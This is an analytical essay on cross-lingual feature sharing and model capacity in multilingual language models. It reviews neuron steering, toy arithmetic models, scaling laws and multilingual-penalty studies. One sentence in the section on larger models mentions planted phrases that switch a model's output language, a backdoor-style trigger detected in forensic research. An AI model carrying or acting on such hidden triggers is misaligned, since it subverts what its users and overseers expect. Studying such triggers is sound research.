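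### From Spanish neurons to English text

Riemenschneider and Frank also used these neurons to influence what BLOOM-560M wrote. They set a concept's 500 neurons to their typical activations on sentences about that concept and let the model write without any other prompt. They did this 100 times for each of the 200 concepts.

When the neurons were chosen from Spanish text, the model at step 10,000 wrote mostly in Spanish, for example about volcanoes and the intensity of a tremor. At step 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English. One example begins, "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday."

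This suggests that the neurons most specific to a concept in Spanish text stopped encoding Spanish along with the concept. But we would also expect English text from a model with no information about which language to use, because English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data. Neurons chosen from Swahili text didn't produce much Swahili at any checkpoint, so the absence of the source language doesn't by itself show that separate encodings have merged.

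The results also don't show that a lack of capacity caused the change. The researchers' own model learned a different set of languages from the BLOOM models, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of size. The two BLOOM models come closer to a test of size, since they learned the same languages from the same text collection. BLOOM-7B1 has almost 13 times as many parameters as BLOOM-560M, yet sharing increased in much the same way. But the researchers used the larger model to confirm the trend, not to measure how sharing depends on capacity, and they tested it on half as many concepts. The paper also calls the overlap in BLOOM-560M substantial "despite the model's vast capacity", which fits poorly with the idea that scarce capacity causes sharing.

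A model's parameter count is also a poor measure of how crowded it is. The researchers' own model has 257 million parameters, but 131 million of them only store a vector for each of its 256,008 tokens, which leaves about half for everything else.

The paper describes the change as compression. A model may compress because it runs out of capacity, or it may discard details that don't help it predict the next token, as the information bottleneck theory that the paper draws on would suggest. For example, a linear probe could identify the language well from every layer early in training, but by step 400,000 its accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%. This could have happened because capacity was scarce or because information about the language wasn't useful so early in the model's computation.

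Some evidence supports the idea that scarce capacity causes sharing. As Riemenschneider and Frank note, Dufter and Schütze (2020) observed that overparameterisation (having more parameters than the task needs) may hinder multilingual performance. Their work belongs to a series of controlled experiments with altered vocabularies and synthetic languages. The effect could happen if a model with spare capacity learns each language separately, so that what it learns in one doesn't help with another. But performance is only an indirect measure of sharing. Overparameterisation also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model trained on very little text can have more spare capacity than a large one trained on a great deal.

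### Two languages for the same arithmetic

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied sharing in a model small enough to control closely. The model, a one-layer transformer with 128 activation dimensions and 512 neurons, learns arithmetic in two artificial languages that have no tokens in common. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7. They varied which operations the model learned and kept the architecture the same.

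When the model learned only addition, the activations for the possible answers varied mainly within about eight dimensions in each language. The two languages used nearly the same dimensions, with an overlap of 0.94, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score 0.21. But the direction for a given number, such as 5, in one language was unrelated to its direction in the other, with an average cosine of 0.015 across numbers.

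The researchers then tested whether the model uses the shared dimensions. They calculated the subspace from one language and removed the variation along it while the model solved problems in the other language. Accuracy fell by 99 percentage points. Removing a subspace taken from a separately trained model lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The shared dimensions are therefore essential to both languages and specific to that model. However, the two languages' subspaces overlap so much that removing one is nearly the same as removing the other.

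Chang and colleagues had warned about this possibility in XLM-R, where languages also vary along similar directions. Languages can share dimensions without sharing features.

The two languages don't line up because correct sums don't determine which number is which. Someone who knows the first language and has a list of correct sums in the second could interpret every number as three times its true value. The sum 2 + 5 = 7 would become 6 + 15 = 21, which is also correct. They could also add 1 to each number on the left and 2 to the answer, which gives 3 + 6 = 9. With 112 possible multipliers and 113 possible shifts, 12,656 ways of matching the numbers are consistent with every sum.

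Other operations rule out some of these matches. Any number minus itself is zero, so subtraction identifies zero. Taking the larger of two numbers reveals their order, and with this operation only the correct match remains. Riemenschneider and Frank propose that entities are more likely to line up across languages when their relations identify them in this way, and they tested this on 20 models for each set of operations:

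| Operations learned | Numbers identified | Subspace overlap | Cosine for 0 | Cosine for other numbers | Transfer: is the answer 0? | Transfer: is the answer 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, learned as two tasks | None | 0.93 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
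| Addition and maximum | All | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

For the last two columns, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise an answer in one language and tested it in the other, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifier for an answer transferred well only if the operations identified that number.

### Why crowding doesn't explain the alignment

These models had the same number of dimensions and neurons, but the similarity between matching numbers ranged from almost 0 to 0.84. If crowding caused numbers to align, a second task should have increased alignment generally. Learning addition twice had hardly any effect, and learning subtraction as a second task aligned only the number zero, which also aligned when subtraction was the only task.

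A change to the architecture gave a similar result. In one version of the addition models, each number used the same vector as an input and as an answer. Any shift then had to move inputs and answers by the same amount, which no longer preserved the sums, so addition identified zero. The change also removed about 29,000 parameters. If a general shortage of parameters caused sharing, other numbers should have become readable across languages too, but only zero did. Using the other language's output vocabulary gave the right answer for 86% of problems whose answer was zero and about 1% of the rest.

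The shared subspace doesn't seem to come from a lack of dimensions either, since two separate eight-dimensional subspaces would take up only 16 of the 128 available. One possible cause is weight decay, which was strong in this experiment. It penalizes large weights, so one circuit that serves both languages may incur a smaller penalty than two, even in a model with room for both. The experiments didn't vary weight decay or model width, so they can't confirm this explanation.

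A shared circuit might also explain why identifiable numbers line up. A model could learn addition and maximum separately in each language without ever aligning the numbers. But if the same neurons compute the answers in both languages, the two sets of numbers have to satisfy the same relations within that circuit, and only the correct match does. Even with addition and maximum, the alignment was incomplete, and reading answers through the other language's vocabulary gave the right number only 12.5% of the time. The combination is also clearly harder to learn than addition alone, since it took 72 training runs to get 20 sufficiently accurate models, compared with 20 runs for addition.

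Real words have far more relations than these numbers do. French and English texts both describe dogs as barking, having owners and chasing cats, which could help a model match "dog" to *chien* without any translations. If so, rare words should match less reliably, because the training text contains too few of their relations. Riemenschneider and Frank expect the same for languages with little training text.

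### Larger models that share more

In the best-known comparison, Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. This contradicts the simple prediction that smaller models share more because their capacity is scarcer. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports dictionary entries shared between French and German in an 8-billion-parameter model but none in a 1-billion-parameter one. However, these entries detect planted phrases that switch the output language, not ordinary concepts.

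One possible explanation is that small models lack the abilities abstraction requires. To represent "large" independently of any language, a model has to convert words into meanings and then back into words, which probably takes several layers. In the transcoder study of five training mixtures, the 12-layer models shared features most in their middle layers, while the four-layer models showed no such peak. A small model could therefore be short of capacity and still be unable to save it by sharing features across languages. To separate the effects of depth and capacity, we would need to compare models with the same number of layers but different widths.

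The small model may also not have learned the concepts in every language. If it has learned "photosynthesis" in English but not in Chinese, it has nothing to share between them. Bogdanov and Huang partly controlled for this by using only problems that a model solved in every language, and their two Qwen3 models of different sizes showed about the same amount of sharing. This suggests that what a model has learned could account for much of the difference between small and large models, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models and one subject. The scarcity hypothesis predicts that the smaller model would share more than the larger one, and even with this control it didn't.

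The dictionaries could also differ in resolution. Suppose one dictionary has a single entry for "dog", active in both English and French. A finer dictionary for the same model might keep that entry and add one specific to English text about dogs and another specific to French. The shared proportion would fall from 100% to a third. A dictionary with too few entries might combine unrelated content from different languages, making sharing look more common than it is. Differences in resolution could therefore exaggerate Haiku's lead or conceal part of it. Researchers could check this by training dictionaries of several sizes on both models.

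Finally, a model with a tenth of the parameters may be no more crowded if it learns only a tenth as many facts. In Guo and colleagues' toy experiments, a narrow network left out some features altogether. This would reconcile the scarcity explanation with the Haiku result and with Dufter and Schütze's observation, because sharing would depend on how much a model has to store relative to its capacity. But it also makes the explanation much harder to test, since nobody has a reliable count of what a language model stores.

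### How many parameters another language needs

We can also ask how much capacity a model needs for each additional language. If the model reuses most of its features across languages, each new language should require little extra capacity.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this with models of 11 sizes, from about 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained them on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each language, and also used models trained on one or two languages. They then fitted a formula for a model's loss on any one of its languages:

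*L* = *L*∞ + *A* *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* *K*^ψ / *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in the language being tested. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to limited parameters, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The exponents φ and ψ determine how these two losses change as the model learns more languages.

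The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that each language does worse when others share the same parameters, which is known as the curse of multilinguality. The negative ψ means that text in other languages partly makes up for a lack of text in the language itself. With 50 languages instead of one, and the same model size and amount of text per language, the parameter term is 54% larger and the data term is 14% smaller.

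According to Longpre and colleagues, a model that is to serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language. We can extend this calculation to other numbers of languages and compare it with a model in which languages share no parameters:

| Number of languages | Parameters needed, by the fitted law | Parameters needed without any sharing | Text needed per language, by the fitted law |
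|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 50 | 0.34 |

If languages shared no parameters, each would have only *N*/*K* of them, and φ would equal α. The published factor of 1.4 implies that α is about 0.45, roughly four times the fitted φ, so by this measure languages share most of the parameters they use.

Languages can save parameters by using the same mechanisms for punctuation, numerals, formatting or copying names from earlier in a text. The loss includes all of these, so a saving in parameters doesn't show that languages share features such as "dog".

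The parameter count also combines all three kinds of capacity. The smallest model has 3 layers and 128 dimensions, and the largest has 40 layers and 3,584 dimensions. Because the vocabulary has about 64,500 entries, its token vectors take up 91% of the parameters in the smallest model but less than 3% in the largest. Much of the increase in parameters among the smaller models therefore comes from longer token vectors. The embedding-space theorem suggests that a lack of activation dimensions may not be why adding languages hurts performance.

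### Transfer in models of different sizes

Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other. They trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of the target and a second language, then compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss. The score is 0 if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens, because half of them are in the second language. It is positive if the second language helps and negative if it interferes.

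At 2 billion parameters, most of this transfer was negative. The average score was −0.23 for language pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Taken at face value, a score of −0.23 means the bilingual model needs about 12% more text in the target language than the monolingual one. However, most scores are estimates from other training signals, because the researchers trained bilingual models for only a small proportion of the pairs.

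The negative scores are consistent with the negative ψ because a second language increases the loss from limited parameters but reduces the loss from limited data. In these pairs, the increase was usually larger than the reduction.

Transfer scores improved as models grew and were better earlier in training. If scarce capacity were the main reason for sharing, we might expect languages to help each other most in small models. A shortage of data explains the pattern better, since text in another language is most useful when a model has seen little of the target language. But the score combines the benefits of sharing with the harm from competition between languages. A large model might score better because its languages compete less for capacity, even if it shares no more features than a small one.

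### Other reasons for a multilingual penalty

Two studies of individual words show how hard it is to attribute a loss in performance to limited capacity. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) examined words whose meaning depends on context, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's representations of the word in two sentences predicted human ratings of how closely the two meanings are related. They used 672 English sentence pairs and 812 Spanish ones.

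One study compared 20 monolingual models with 4 multilingual ones. The multilingual models' representations explained less of the variation in human ratings. After adjustment for model size, layer and language, the proportion explained was 0.16 lower.

Trott and Rivière considered three possible causes. Multilingual models represented the words of a sentence in a narrower range of directions. In Spanish, they gave less attention to the word that settles the meaning. They also split words into more tokens, because their vocabulary has to cover more languages. When a statistical model included all three measures, adding whether a language model was multilingual no longer improved the fit.

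The three explanations are not equally well supported. The range of directions barely improved the fit by itself. Attention improved it considerably, but models that paid more attention to the clarifying word did worse, the opposite of what was expected. The results for tokens were in the expected direction, but splitting a word into pieces can make it harder to represent even if no features overlap. Trott and Rivière stress that these are correlations, and that differences in tokenization might cause the differences in attention and the range of directions. A limited vocabulary is also a different constraint from a shortage of activation dimensions, neurons or parameters in the model's layers.

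The other study varied the number of languages directly. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained small models to correct informal spelling, such as changing "tmrw" to "tomorrow". All the models had 1.49 million parameters and started from random weights. Rahbar trained them on random sets of 1 to 12 language datasets, in 390 runs. The score was the proportion of possible corrections that a model made, minus the errors it introduced.

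For the ten datasets on which the models were useful, the average score was 0.312 with one training language, peaked at 0.316 with two, and fell to 0.191 with all twelve. The English score fell from 0.384 to 0.088. In Spanish and Italian, the models always introduced more errors than they corrected, but they did less damage when they also trained on other languages. Rahbar suggests that the Spanish and Italian data had too few examples of words that need correction.

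In a second series of runs, Rahbar kept the total amount of training data the same. The average fell by 52% from its peak, compared with 40% in the first series. He concludes that the amount of data doesn't explain the decline. But with a fixed total, each language has less data whenever another is added, so we would expect a steeper fall if the amount of data does matter. The first series is better evidence for his conclusion, because each language kept all its data.

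Even in the first series, languages in larger mixtures may have received less training. A run could last at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. An English-only model could go through its 35,000 training tokens up to 58 times, while a model trained on all twelve datasets, which total about 288,000 tokens, could go through each about seven times. Rahbar used early stopping, so some runs were shorter, but the larger mixtures could still have led to worse results on English because the models received less training on it.

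Some words are also impossible to correct without knowing the language. The model receives one word at a time, and its vocabulary has no symbol for the language. "u" should become "you" in English but stay unchanged in Dutch, where it is a correctly spelled pronoun, so even a model with unlimited capacity could not get both right.

Rahbar acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between fewer effective parameters per language, less training and interference between representations. A larger model, a longer run and a symbol for the language would each address a different cause, but the study used only one model size. To establish interference, we would also have to measure whether features from one language add false signals to the readouts of another, which neither study did.
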